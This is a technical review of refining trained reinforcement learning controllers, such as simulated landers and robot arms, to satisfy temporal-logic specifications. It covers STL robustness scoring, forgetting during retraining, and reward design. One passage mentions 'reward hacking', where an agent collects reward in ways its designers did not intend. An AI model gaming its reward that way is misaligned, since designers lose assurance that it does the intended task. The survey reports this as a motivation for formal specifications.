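# Retraining a Reinforcement Learning Agent to Better Satisfy a Formal Specification

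## Policies, specifications and partial satisfaction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Engineers use this method for robots, vehicles and other machines whose good behaviour is easier to score than to program by hand, but the score rarely covers everything they want. For example, a landing craft can collect nearly all the available reward and still sometimes tilt too far near the ground. If its designers write "no steep tilt near the ground" in a formal language, a computer can check whether the craft complied on any run. Such a requirement is called a specification. Refinement means changing a trained agent that already works so that it better meets its specification. It is usually called repair when the aim is to remove known violations.

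### States, actions, reward and return

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a probability for every possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every transition. For a lander, a state could consist of position, velocity and tilt, and an action could be an engine setting. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Engineers also call it a controller when the system is physical. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 received fifty steps from now adds about 60 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the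 highest expected return, which is the average over runs.

Policy-gradient methods conduct that search by adjusting the network's weights directly. A widely used one is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage A, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Many such steps on one batch tend to change the policy destructively, so PPO tracks the ratio w between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), typically with ε = 0.2. For an action with A = 1, the objective stops growing once w passes 1.2, so raising the probability further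 gains nothing. If w has fallen to 0.5, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the objective reflects the full drop and the next step can reverse it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit. The limit applies to one batch at a time, so over hundreds of batches the policy can still move far from where it began.

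### Why a well-rewarded policy can break a requirement

Sometimes the reward omits the requirement. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tested a trained lander that was required to land within a set distance of two flags. They found runs that earned more than 200 points and landed without damage, but outside the permitted zone. The obvious fix is to add a penalty to the reward, but the penalty is hard to tune. If it is too small, the agent can still earn more by violating the requirement, and if it is too large, it outweighs the reward for the task. A policy may also collect reward in ways its designers never intended. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this "reward hacking" among the reasons for stating requirements formally.

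Failures can also be too rare to noticeably change an average score. Suppose a lander earns 250 points on a normal run and nothing on a crash, and crashes once in a thousand runs. Its mean score is 249.75, and a lander that never crashed would score 250, a difference too small to see on a training curve. Rare crashes are also hard to learn from. If each batch holds twenty runs, 98% of batches contain no crash, and those batches carry no information about how to prevent one.

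Then there are conditions that training never included. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta shifted the lander's starting position and velocity, as faulty sensor readings might, and searched 200 trials for violations. They found about 41 in a policy that had already converged to a high reward. A second policy, which they trained from the beginning with a penalty for violations, did no better, with 42. They put this down to the disturbances: the penalty had been there during training and the disturbances had not. (These counts come from a search that hunts for failures, so they should not be read as a failure rate of one in five.)

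### Safety, reach-avoid, LTL and STL

The simplest specifications are safety requirements, under which something bad must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and a slightly richer one of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. Formally, a requirement is a safety requirement if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. The violation may come well after the mistake that causes it. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, and from some point on braking cannot stop it in time. The states from which no action can prevent a violation form the losing set.

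A lander can obey a safety rule about tilt by hovering forever. Reach-avoid requirements rule this out because the agent must reach a goal region and stay out of the unsafe region on the way. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a run counts as safe from the moment it enters the goal.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) covers both kinds and a good deal more. Its building blocks are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the break room". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds four operators for time: next, eventually, always and until. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) writes a taxi's job as "eventually (p and eventually q)", with p for picking up the passenger and q for delivering them. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office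 robot that must visit two offices again and again, keep out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. In LTL this becomes

always eventually O₁, and always eventually O₂, and always (busy implies not C), and eventually B.

No finite simulation can refute the last clause, because the robot could still go to the break room after the simulation ends. The third clause is a safety requirement, so a single step that violates it refutes it permanently.

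Signal temporal logic (STL) is the variant for measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a number with a threshold, such as "height is at least 5", and its temporal operators have time intervals, such as "eventually, between 10 and 20 seconds from now". Because the interval sets a deadline, a finite run can fail an "eventually" clause.

### Robustness, with a lander as the example

A yes-or-no verdict hides how close a run came. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that if x must not exceed c, the verdict is the same for a hair's breadth over the limit and for a gross breach. Their remedy builds on a measure from Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and it takes very little machinery. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Then "and" is the minimum of two values,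 "or" is the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. Now keep these operations, and let each basic statement contribute its actual distance from the threshold in place of ±1. The result is the robustness of the run, written ρ:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
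| always φ, from a to b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |

To score a formula, a program starts from its basic statements and works outwards.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use this rule for their lander: when its height is below 5, its angle must be at least −0.5. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the rule reads: always (height ≥ 5 or angle ≥ −0.5). The table turns "or" into a maximum and "always" into a minimum over time. The robustness of a run is therefore the minimum over time of max(height − 5, angle + 0.5). Here is a run with three states:

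| Height | Angle | height − 5 | angle + 0.5 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.9 | 3 | −0.4 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The run scores −0.3, so it violates the rule because of its last state. The steep tilt at height 8 does not lower the score because the rule does not apply at that height. If the last angle were −0.45 instead of −0.8, that state would score 0.05. The run's score would then be the minimum of 3, 0.1 and 0.05, which is 0.05, so the run would satisfy the rule.

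Donzé and Maler also prove that the size of the robustness value gives a margin of error. If a run has robustness r > 0, any other run also passes as long as each quantity that the formula compares with a threshold stays within r of its value in the first run at every moment. For the corrected lander, an error of 0.04 in the angle would not change the verdict, but an error of 0.06 could.

For an "or", the STL rule takes the larger of the two distances, but Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta add them in their search. The middle state of the run then scores −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which by their reading signals a violation, although the lander is within its permitted tilt. They rescale the variables before adding them, but a large negative term can still outweigh a positive one. Their list of lander requirements also contains a clause that, as printed, requires an angle "greater than −1 or less than 1" near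 the ground. Every number meets that condition, so they presumably meant "and".

Robustness also has limitations. It measures only the worst moment, so a lander that comes close to the limit once scores the same as one that stays equally close all the way down. It mixes units, since the 3 in the first row of the lander table is a distance and the 0.1 in the second is an angle. It is also insensitive to timing. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that reach the same peak inside a time window and so get the same score for "eventually positive", even though one of them very nearly misses the deadline. And because the score depends on the whole run, it cannot simply replace a reward that the agent receives at each step. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) starts from this difficulty.

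### Four meanings of "partly satisfies"

Authors say that a policy partly satisfies its specification in at least four situations, and a method that helps in one may be useless in another.

Partial satisfaction often means that some runs fail. For example, the lander might start from the same place each time under different winds and comply in 95 runs out of 100. The natural measure of this is the satisfaction rate, the share of runs that meet the specification from a stated set of starting conditions. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) uses the underlying probability as its test of success. Its method trains a policy and compares the policy's probability of satisfying the specification with a threshold. If the probability is too low, the method refines the specification and trains a new policy from scratch. Satisfaction rate and average robustness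 can rank policies differently. A policy with nine runs at a robustness of 0.1 and one at −0.1 has a satisfaction rate of 90% and a mean robustness of 0.08, while one with five runs at 3 and five at −0.1 has a rate of 50% and a mean of 1.45. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) trained separate policies for satisfaction probability and average robustness. The policies trained for robustness did better on both measures in the paper's two robot-navigation simulations. That is encouraging, but two case studies are too few to establish a general rule.

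A policy can also fail every time it starts from certain regions. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta illustrate this with a toy grid that has two starting cells. The highest-reward route to the goal from one cell is safe, but the one from the other passes through a forbidden cell. Averaging over starting states hides this pattern. If the bad region makes up 1% of all starting states, the satisfaction rate is 99%, but a user who starts there sees only failures. The fix also differs, since a fault confined to one region may be correctable by changing the policy only there.

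A policy may meet most clauses of a specification on every run but miss one each time. An office robot that does everything except visit the break room therefore has a satisfaction rate of zero, which hides how much of the task it completes. There may be no better policy. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021), obstacles surround a region the robot must visit, so the probability of satisfying the whole formula is zero whatever the robot does. The paper uses a penalty that grows with the amount of violation. Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, also train for the smallest violation when full compliance is impossible. Robustness helps little here because its "and" rule takes the minimum over the clauses, so it reflects only the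 worst clause.

In the fourth situation, nobody has seen the policy fail or proved that it cannot. Falsification uses simulation to search for counterexamples, which are states, starting conditions or runs on which the policy violates the specification. As Manganaris and colleagues stress, finding none does not guarantee that none exist. Even 200 independent random runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 1.5%. Formal verification tries to prove that the policy satisfies the specification in every case in a stated set, but a failed attempt does not show that the policy violates it. A verifier of the kind that Kresse and colleagues use computes a region somewhat larger than the one the system can reach. If that larger region includes an unsafe state, the controller may be dangerous, or the unsafe state may lie only in the part the system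 cannot reach. Better computing cannot always settle which is true, because the exact question is undecidable for sufficiently complex systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching.

### The refinement problem

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides a useful template, which is to maximise the expected return subject to satisfying a temporal logic constraint with at least a chosen probability. The template doesn't include an old policy, whereas refinement starts with one, and its owner has reasons to keep most of it. Retraining should therefore raise the satisfaction rate, ideally to a stated level or until satisfaction can be proved, while lowering the expected return by no more than a tolerable amount. It should also introduce few regressions, which are violations where the old policy was correct.

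Regressions have to be counted separately because the satisfaction rate shows only the net effect of fixes and regressions. Suppose the old policy fails from 50 of 1,000 starting states, and retraining fixes 45 of those but breaks 20 others. The rate rises from 95% to 97.5%, even though the new policy fails from 20 states where the old one succeeded. To find these regressions, an evaluator has to run both policies from the same starting states, under the same disturbances, and compare the results pair by pair. Kresse and colleagues see this risk as a reason to avoid ordinary retraining altogether, because it changes the policy globally and a correction for one state can spoil the action in another. They define repair as reaching certified safety, a proof that covers all the stated starting states, while keeping as much of the original behaviour as possible.

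Retraining can't help when the agent starts in the losing set, because no policy can satisfy the specification from there. If 3% of the starting states have the car too close to the cliff and moving too fast to stop, no policy can succeed from more than 97% of them. Improving on that requires a better brake or a narrower set of allowed starting states.

Refinement competes with two other options. One is a shield, a separate component that replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs and leaves the policy unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs in advance from the safety part of the specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the agent's choice when it is unsafe. Either way, it interferes as little as possible, and its guarantee does not depend on how well the agent has learned. The guarantee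 does require the model to include every dangerous thing the real environment can do. The shield also can never be removed, because the fault remains in the policy. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered overriding their lander's actions in this way but decided against it, arguing that a policy under constant correction never discovers a more rewarding way around the trouble spot. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it by running a shielded version.

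The other option is to train a new policy from scratch, with random initial weights and the specification included from the start. This discards the old policy's competence along with its mistakes. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training from scratch with local repair on four benchmarks in which new obstacles appeared after deployment and invalidated an existing safety proof. Local repair succeeded in every case, within tens of seconds on average, and the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Training from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, local repair was on average 17.3 times faster. Those failures overstate how hard it is to learn a safe policy, because each retraining run also had to produce a new proof.

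## What changes when learning starts from a trained policy

Retraining starts with an agent that already does its job. Its weights encode skills that a random network lacks. Its critic, a second network that estimates the expected return from a state or an action, already predicts returns under the old objective well. Its action distribution has usually narrowed to the actions that earned reward, and the states it tends to visit become the new training data. Each of these can help or hinder retraining, depending largely on how much the compliant behaviour differs from the old behaviour.

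### Useful exploration from the first episode

A lander with random weights tumbles to the ground on nearly every run. It often breaks the tilt rule, but it almost never produces a compliant landing that training could reinforce. A trained lander can produce one from the first episode. Suppose compliance takes twenty correct decisions in a row. An agent that gets each one right half the time complies about once in a million runs. An old policy that gets each of nineteen right 99% of the time, and the remaining one right 10% of the time, complies about once in twelve runs.

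*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's coverage as the average number of attempts before it produces an optimal response. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) has a similar measure for policies that learned from demonstrations. If a policy is at least γ times as likely as the demonstrator to pick each demonstrated action, it may need up to 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrator to try that action, or up to 20 times as many when γ = 0.05.

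The most reliable policy isn't always the best starting point. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies from different points in their original training. A much earlier checkpoint succeeded less often on a single attempt but covered a wider range of behaviour. Depending on the task, starting from it could give worse results early in fine-tuning but better results with a larger training budget. An owner who kept the intermediate checkpoints may want to try starting from one of them.

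### When the compliant behaviour lies far from the old one

For continuous actions such as thrust, the policy network often outputs a mean, and the agent samples its action from a normal distribution around that mean with standard deviation σ. Training tends to shrink σ because random departures from a good action reduce reward. Suppose satisfying the specification requires a thrust at least one unit above the old mean. With σ = 0.5, the agent tries this on about 2% of its steps. With σ = 0.1, it practically never does, because the required thrust is at least ten standard deviations from the mean.

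Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether widening a trained policy's action distribution helps it adapt. They used PPO to train a simulated seven-joint arm to reach target positions, locked its first joint, and continued training for 500 iterations. Some agents kept their narrow distribution, with or without a small bonus for randomness. For the others, the researchers reset σ, the distribution's standard deviation, once to its initial value of 1. Over 30 random seeds, the agents with the reset adapted far better and had solved the task after 100 iterations. On a real arm, the reset policy scored 0.045 over 50 targets, and the others scored between −0.009 and −0.013. The real-arm test used only one trained policy per method, so its very small p-values reflect variation between targets and provide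 little information about variation between training runs. The simulated result is stronger evidence, but it comes from a change in the arm's body, whereas a repair changes what the arm must do. Widening the distribution during a repair also has a drawback, because the agent will break rules it used to keep while it experiments.

Even a policy that tries the compliant action can become less likely to choose it. For example, suppose a decision has three options: a bad action with reward 0, a decent one with 0.9 and the best one with 1. The old policy picks them with probabilities 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05, so its average reward is 0.59. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.186 for the decent action and 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02 for the best one.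 The decent action's score rises so much more that the best action becomes less likely, since the probabilities must sum to one, even though the average reward rises.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting policy needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response. They prove that REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their problem involves a single decision and was designed with language models in mind, and this worst case may not be typical. Still, when an agent is retrained to satisfy a specification, a nearly compliant behavior that earns a good reward could play the same role as the decent action.

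### Value estimates for the wrong objective

The critic of a trained lander predicts points for landing. If retraining adds a penalty for steep tilt, its predictions become too high wherever the old policy tends to tilt. Say it predicts 250 points from some state where the policy, with the penalty, now earns 230. PPO judges actions against that prediction, so everything the agent does there appears 20 points worse than usual, and the update makes good and bad actions alike less probable. (Many implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages. This cancels an error that is the same everywhere, but not one that differs between states.)

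Algorithms that estimate the value of individual actions can spread such errors, because they train the critic partly on its own output. The target for an action's value is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when that estimate is wrong, using agents that learned from a fixed dataset and then continued training in the live environment without it. The first live runs contain states and actions that the dataset lacked, and these critics give them low values. The low values enter the targets and pull down the estimates for good actions nearby. The policy then moves away from behaviour that worked and may lose the skill before the critic recovers.

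On a simulated kitchen task, two of the three algorithms that Zhou and colleagues tested fell to almost no successes and never recovered. The third dipped and recovered but struggled to improve beyond its starting level. They call a drop with possible recovery "unlearning" and a practically permanent one "forgetting", a distinction that helps when deciding whether to abort a retraining run that has started badly. In these experiments, only the data changed and the reward stayed the same. A repair usually changes the reward as well, which adds a source of error that they did not measure.

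Their remedy is to freeze the old policy for the first 5,000 steps, collect its runs, and only then start updating both networks. With this warm-up, agents learned faster and reached higher performance than with existing methods, including ones that kept the old dataset. The warm-up needed seems to depend on the algorithm. *Beyond Validation Loss* used a critic warm-up of one million steps with one method because learning slowed or stalled with less. Another option is to keep the old critic for the task and train a separate one for the specification. The old critic then stays accurate for the old objective as long as the policy changes little.

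### Forgetting in states that retraining seldom visits

Because states share the same weights, correcting the action in one state can make the actions in others worse. Training can undo these errors as long as the agent keeps visiting the affected states. If the agent doesn't visit them, the errors accumulate unnoticed.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. Their pre-trained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. While it was learning to hammer and push, it never reached the later stages, and after 100,000 steps its success rate on the last one had fallen to zero. When it did reach that stage, it had to relearn it and arrived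 at a different solution. Plain fine-tuning was almost indistinguishable from training from scratch. When they added a penalty for departing from the old policy's actions on a stored set of states, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time.

The same thing happened with a better starting policy in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon of many levels. The pre-trained network imitated a strong rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points, but it rarely got past the first level. Plain fine-tuning made the network worse, and it did not recover. When fine-tuning included a penalty for diverging from the pre-trained policy, applied this time on the states the agent currently visited, the score passed 10,000.

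Repair can produce this pattern by concentrating training on the states where violations start. If those are 1% of the initial states, training seldom visits the other 99%, and forgetting there shows up as regressions. The protective penalties need adjusting for repair. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that they can do harm when the old policy is suboptimal, because they hold back improvement. A policy under repair is suboptimal exactly where it violates the specification, so the penalty should apply everywhere else. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) also found harm when an imitation term stays active in live training without the old data. The policy's actions became less varied, the agent covered fewer states and value learning failed.

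Later work qualifies the finding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, in large language and robot models. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. They found that forgetting depends on how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones on the new task. But an agent can forget less than a supervised model and still forget too much. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats forgetting as a major difficulty when robot models move on to reinforcement learning.

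The size of the shift also does not fully explain how much earlier performance a model keeps. In a small language-model experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two retrained models had drifted by almost the same amount, 0.01093 and 0.01092 on the paper's scale, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The paper attributes the difference to the states on which each model was updated, which fits the account of Wołczyk and colleagues.

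### Loss of plasticity

A long-trained network may also learn new targets more slowly than a fresh one, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues described one form of it, primacy bias, in which an agent overfits its earliest experience and then learns poorly from what follows. To counter this, they periodically reset parts of the network while keeping the stored experience. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that resets alone don't cure the bias, because training still samples the older experience considerably more often. *AltNet* (2025) calls the underlying cause unknown.

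In the experiment closest to refinement, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated maze on a fixed dataset for 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 million steps (*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*). All four reached similar scores, so a better start could not explain any later difference. Over 20 seeds, policies trained longer on the dataset improved less in live training, and those trained for 1 or 2 million steps hardly improved at all. The share of active units in the network fell along with the improvement, but this correlation doesn't prove that inactive units caused the slowdown.

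They then trained a fresh network to copy the old policy's actions and continued training from the copy. The final score, summed over 16 tasks, rose by 35% with one learning algorithm and 20% with another, though the score on one running task fell from 65 to 51. A copy is only approximate, and each copying error could make the policy satisfy its specification less well, so the copy needs testing before retraining starts.

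Some apparent loss of plasticity may be lost exploration. On a walking task with changing floor friction, Dohare and colleagues (2024) reported the best results from a method that continually re-initialises little-used weights. When Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds, ordinary PPO did as well as a leading remedy once they gave it the same σ throughout training. With the randomness switched off at test time, the re-initialisation method scored 20% lower than both. Their result covers only PPO with Gaussian policies, but resetting σ takes one line of code, so it is worth trying before replacing the network.

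Other failures depend on what the agent learned first. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) ran 780 experiments in which a simulated robot arm learned one task and then another, each for 3 million steps. They used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. In a separate three-task test, both algorithms learned to push an object around a wall almost perfectly from scratch, but failed completely after first learning to sweep an object into a hole. Four remedies for plasticity loss did not close the gap. The same networks did much better on the third task, which was to close a window. A general inability to learn would not explain this. Across the two-task experiments, the damage varied with the pair of tasks and was generally worse for PPO than for SAC. Repair normally keeps the task and adds a requirement, so this problem should affect it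 less, but none of these experiments tested that case.

It is also unclear how early plasticity loss sets in. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three control tasks with added noise and found plasticity loss most pronounced early in training. In their hardest settings, agents failed mainly because of unstable value estimates, not plasticity loss.

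### A Lagrangian comparison with and without pre-training

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, compared training with and without a preliminary phase under an STL requirement. They maximise the expected task return J subject to a second expected return, J_STL, staying above a threshold l. A Lagrangian turns this into a single objective:

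J + κ(J_STL − l), with κ ≥ 0.

The policy is trained to raise this quantity while the multiplier κ adapts. When J_STL is below the threshold, κ grows and gives the specification more weight; when J_STL is above it, κ shrinks and the task reward counts for more. The user doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty in advance but still has to choose l. Two critics estimate the two returns separately.

Their simulated two-wheeled robot has two target regions. The first formula requires that, at any time in the first 900 steps, the robot visit both regions within the next 99 steps. The second requires it to enter one of them within 450 steps and stay for another 49. The task reward penalises control effort and leaving the working area.

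For the first formula, the STL reward is −1 at each step where the robot's last 100 states do not include both regions, and practically 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99 and the threshold is −40. The robot starts outside both regions and loses a point per step until it has visited both, so the threshold allows about 50 steps for that first trip. Discounting makes the constraint weaker than the formula. A robot that patrolled correctly for 500 steps and then stopped would violate the formula but lose less than one further point. Ikemoto and Ushio sensibly also report the success rate over 100 runs.

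In one case the agent trained on the full objective from the start, and in the other it trained on the STL reward alone for 300,000 steps before the task reward was added. Both cases used 600,000 steps in total. The results are given as curves and cover 10 seeds for each formula.

| Formula | No pre-training | 300,000 pre-training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both regions repeatedly | Takes many steps to approach the STL threshold, while the task reward falls | Approaches the threshold relatively quickly, then improves the task reward |
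| Enter one region and stay | Task reward stays high, but the STL reward stays far below the threshold | Approaches the threshold, then improves the task reward |

Ikemoto and Ushio attribute the slow start on the first formula to a lack of experience that satisfies it. The robot rarely satisfies the formula by chance, so κ keeps growing and the specification eventually outweighs everything else. Pre-training provides the missing experience. Success rates rose together with the STL reward on both formulas.

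In this comparison, the agent learns the specification first and the task reward second, which is the reverse of ordinary repair. Neither case starts from a policy trained for reward, so the comparison doesn't show that repair works. Such a policy would be a particularly bad start in this example, because a robot that stands still uses no fuel and earns nearly the maximum reward. The comparison does support the narrower point that an agent makes better use of a Lagrangian when it already produces compliant runs, which gives a policy that partly satisfies its specification an advantage over one that never does. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's comparison of four lander policies is closer to ordinary repair because it includes retraining a lander that already earned high reward.

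SAC normally keeps two copies of each critic to counter over-optimistic estimates. In one of the paper's side experiments, an agent trained without this safeguard still came close to the STL threshold in pre-training, but its STL performance deteriorated once the task reward was added. An agent can therefore lose compliance it has already learned when the objective changes, even if the new objective still includes the specification.

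### What a fair cost comparison counts

Ikemoto and Ushio count pre-training inside the total budget, which makes their two cases directly comparable. Other authors leave it out. Zhou and colleagues plot a pre-trained agent from step 0 against one that starts from random weights with the old dataset in its memory. Ahn and colleagues don't count the 3 million steps that the fine-tuned agent spent on its first task. In both comparisons the omission favours the pre-trained agent, so it is misleading when that agent wins. When that agent loses, a full count would only make the loss clearer.

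Whether to count the original training depends on the decision being made. Suppose the original training took 5 million steps, finding the failures takes 0.2 million, retraining takes 1 million, and training from scratch with the specification included takes 6 million. An owner who already has the policy needs 1.2 million steps to refine it, a fifth of what training from scratch would take. A team with no policy yet would need 6.2 million steps to train and refine one, compared with 6 million from scratch, so refinement saves nothing unless the team expects to refine the same policy several times.

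Any comparison of retraining with training from scratch should count the failure search and every repeat of it, since retraining depends on them. It should also count verification, for both policies if both must come with a proof. Verification and training on a fixed dataset take computing time but no steps in the environment, so a comparison in environment steps alone omits the computation for both.

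Finally, a fair comparison requires both routes to reach the same satisfaction rate and a similar task return, and it must count failed attempts. If only one retraining run in five meets the specification, getting a compliant policy takes five runs on average, plus the tests that reject the other four. Lv and colleagues' speed comparison between local repair and training from scratch leaves out failed attempts, so it understates the difference in time per success.

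## Training on a score computed from the specification

Retraining a policy to satisfy a specification requires a training signal that ranks compliant behaviour above violations. The most direct one is a penalty each time the agent breaks a rule. Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested such a penalty on a simulated spacecraft docking task. PPO agents trained without the penalty docked in 27% of test episodes and averaged 144 violations per episode. Those trained with the penalty docked in 93% and averaged about one violation. For SAC agents, the penalty reduced violations from 312 per episode to 15, but almost none of them docked with or without it. All these agents were trained from scratch.

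A penalty works well for a rule that a program can check from the current state. It is harder to write one for "visit A before B" or "return within 30 steps", and a fixed penalty is the same for slight and serious violations. STL robustness addresses both problems because it scores a whole run by how strongly it satisfies or violates the specification. *Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards* (Li, Belta and Vasile, 2017) was an early paper to use this kind of score as the reward, with a related logic called TLTL.

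### STLGym: a wrapper that replaces the reward

Writing such a reward by hand for every task is slow and easy to get wrong. Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022), in *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, automated it with a tool called STLGym. STLGym is a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and any environment that follows Gym, OpenAI's widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning. It passes each action to the environment, records the quantities in the formula, such as height and angle, and sends the record to RTAMT, a library that computes robustness. The agent then receives a reward based on that robustness instead of the original reward. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because only the reward is different.

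The user can split a requirement into several formulas and give each a weight, which is 1 by default. A timed formula needs a record of a fixed length, called its horizon. For example, "at any time in the first 900 steps, visit the region within the next 99" needs 999 steps. An untimed "always" has no fixed limit, so its record must go back to the start of the episode.

STLGym supports both dense rewards, which arrive throughout the episode, and sparse rewards, which arrive at its end. Suppose an agent has to keep some margin above zero for ten steps, and each step's reward is the robustness of the run so far. One run keeps a margin of 1 for nine steps and then slips to −0.1, so its rewards add up to 9 × 1 − 0.1 = 8.9. Another run keeps a margin of 0.5 throughout, and its rewards add up to 5. The run that violates the specification therefore gets the higher return. A single reward at the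 end ranks the runs correctly, at −0.1 and 0.5, but it makes it harder to tell which actions were responsible for the result, especially in an episode of, say, 500 steps.

To refine an existing policy with such a tool, an engineer loads the trained weights, wraps the environment to replace its reward, and continues training. The old critic's estimates no longer fit, as after any change of reward, and here the new reward is also on a different scale. The new reward covers the task only if the formula does, so the engineer must either write the task into the formula or add the old reward back.

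The STLGym paper claims that the tool trains agents to satisfy specifications better than traditional approaches do, and that it refines learned behaviour to match a specification better. Hamilton lists retraining agents that don't yet comply among the tool's uses, and one of the five case studies in the dissertation is called "Retraining With New Goal". The chapter uses two standard test problems, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, each with at most four state variables. The case study is therefore a small demonstration, and weak evidence about a large policy that already complies on most runs.

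*SAFE-SMART* (2025) used a similar workflow on larger systems. It checked recorded runs of a PPO agent against STL requirements, changed the reward based on the results, and trained a second model on the new reward. Compliance improved in both applications, a virtual racing game and a mobile robot. A person read the STL scores and adjusted the reward, so the agent never trained on robustness itself. The improvement could come from the better reward alone, so the results don't show how much, if at all, starting from a trained policy helps.

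### Four weaknesses of robustness as a reward

**History.** Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward. Under "visit A, then B", a robot that reaches B should get a reward only if it has already visited A, which its current position doesn't show. The usual fix is to include recent states in the agent's input. Ikemoto and Ushio, for example, included the last 100 states. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, point out that the number of possible inputs then grows exponentially with the length of the history. On a grid of 100 cells, a robot has 10 billion possible histories of five positions.

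This also complicates repair. A policy network that takes only the current state needs new inputs for the history. If the weights on these inputs start at zero, the enlarged network initially behaves exactly like the old one, and training can then change it gradually. The critic needs the same extension.

The score for an "always" clause is the minimum margin over time, so one step determines it. Suppose a lander tilts too far twice, with margins of −0.3 and −0.29. If training fixes the first tilt completely, the score rises by only 0.01, even though the agent has removed half of its violations.

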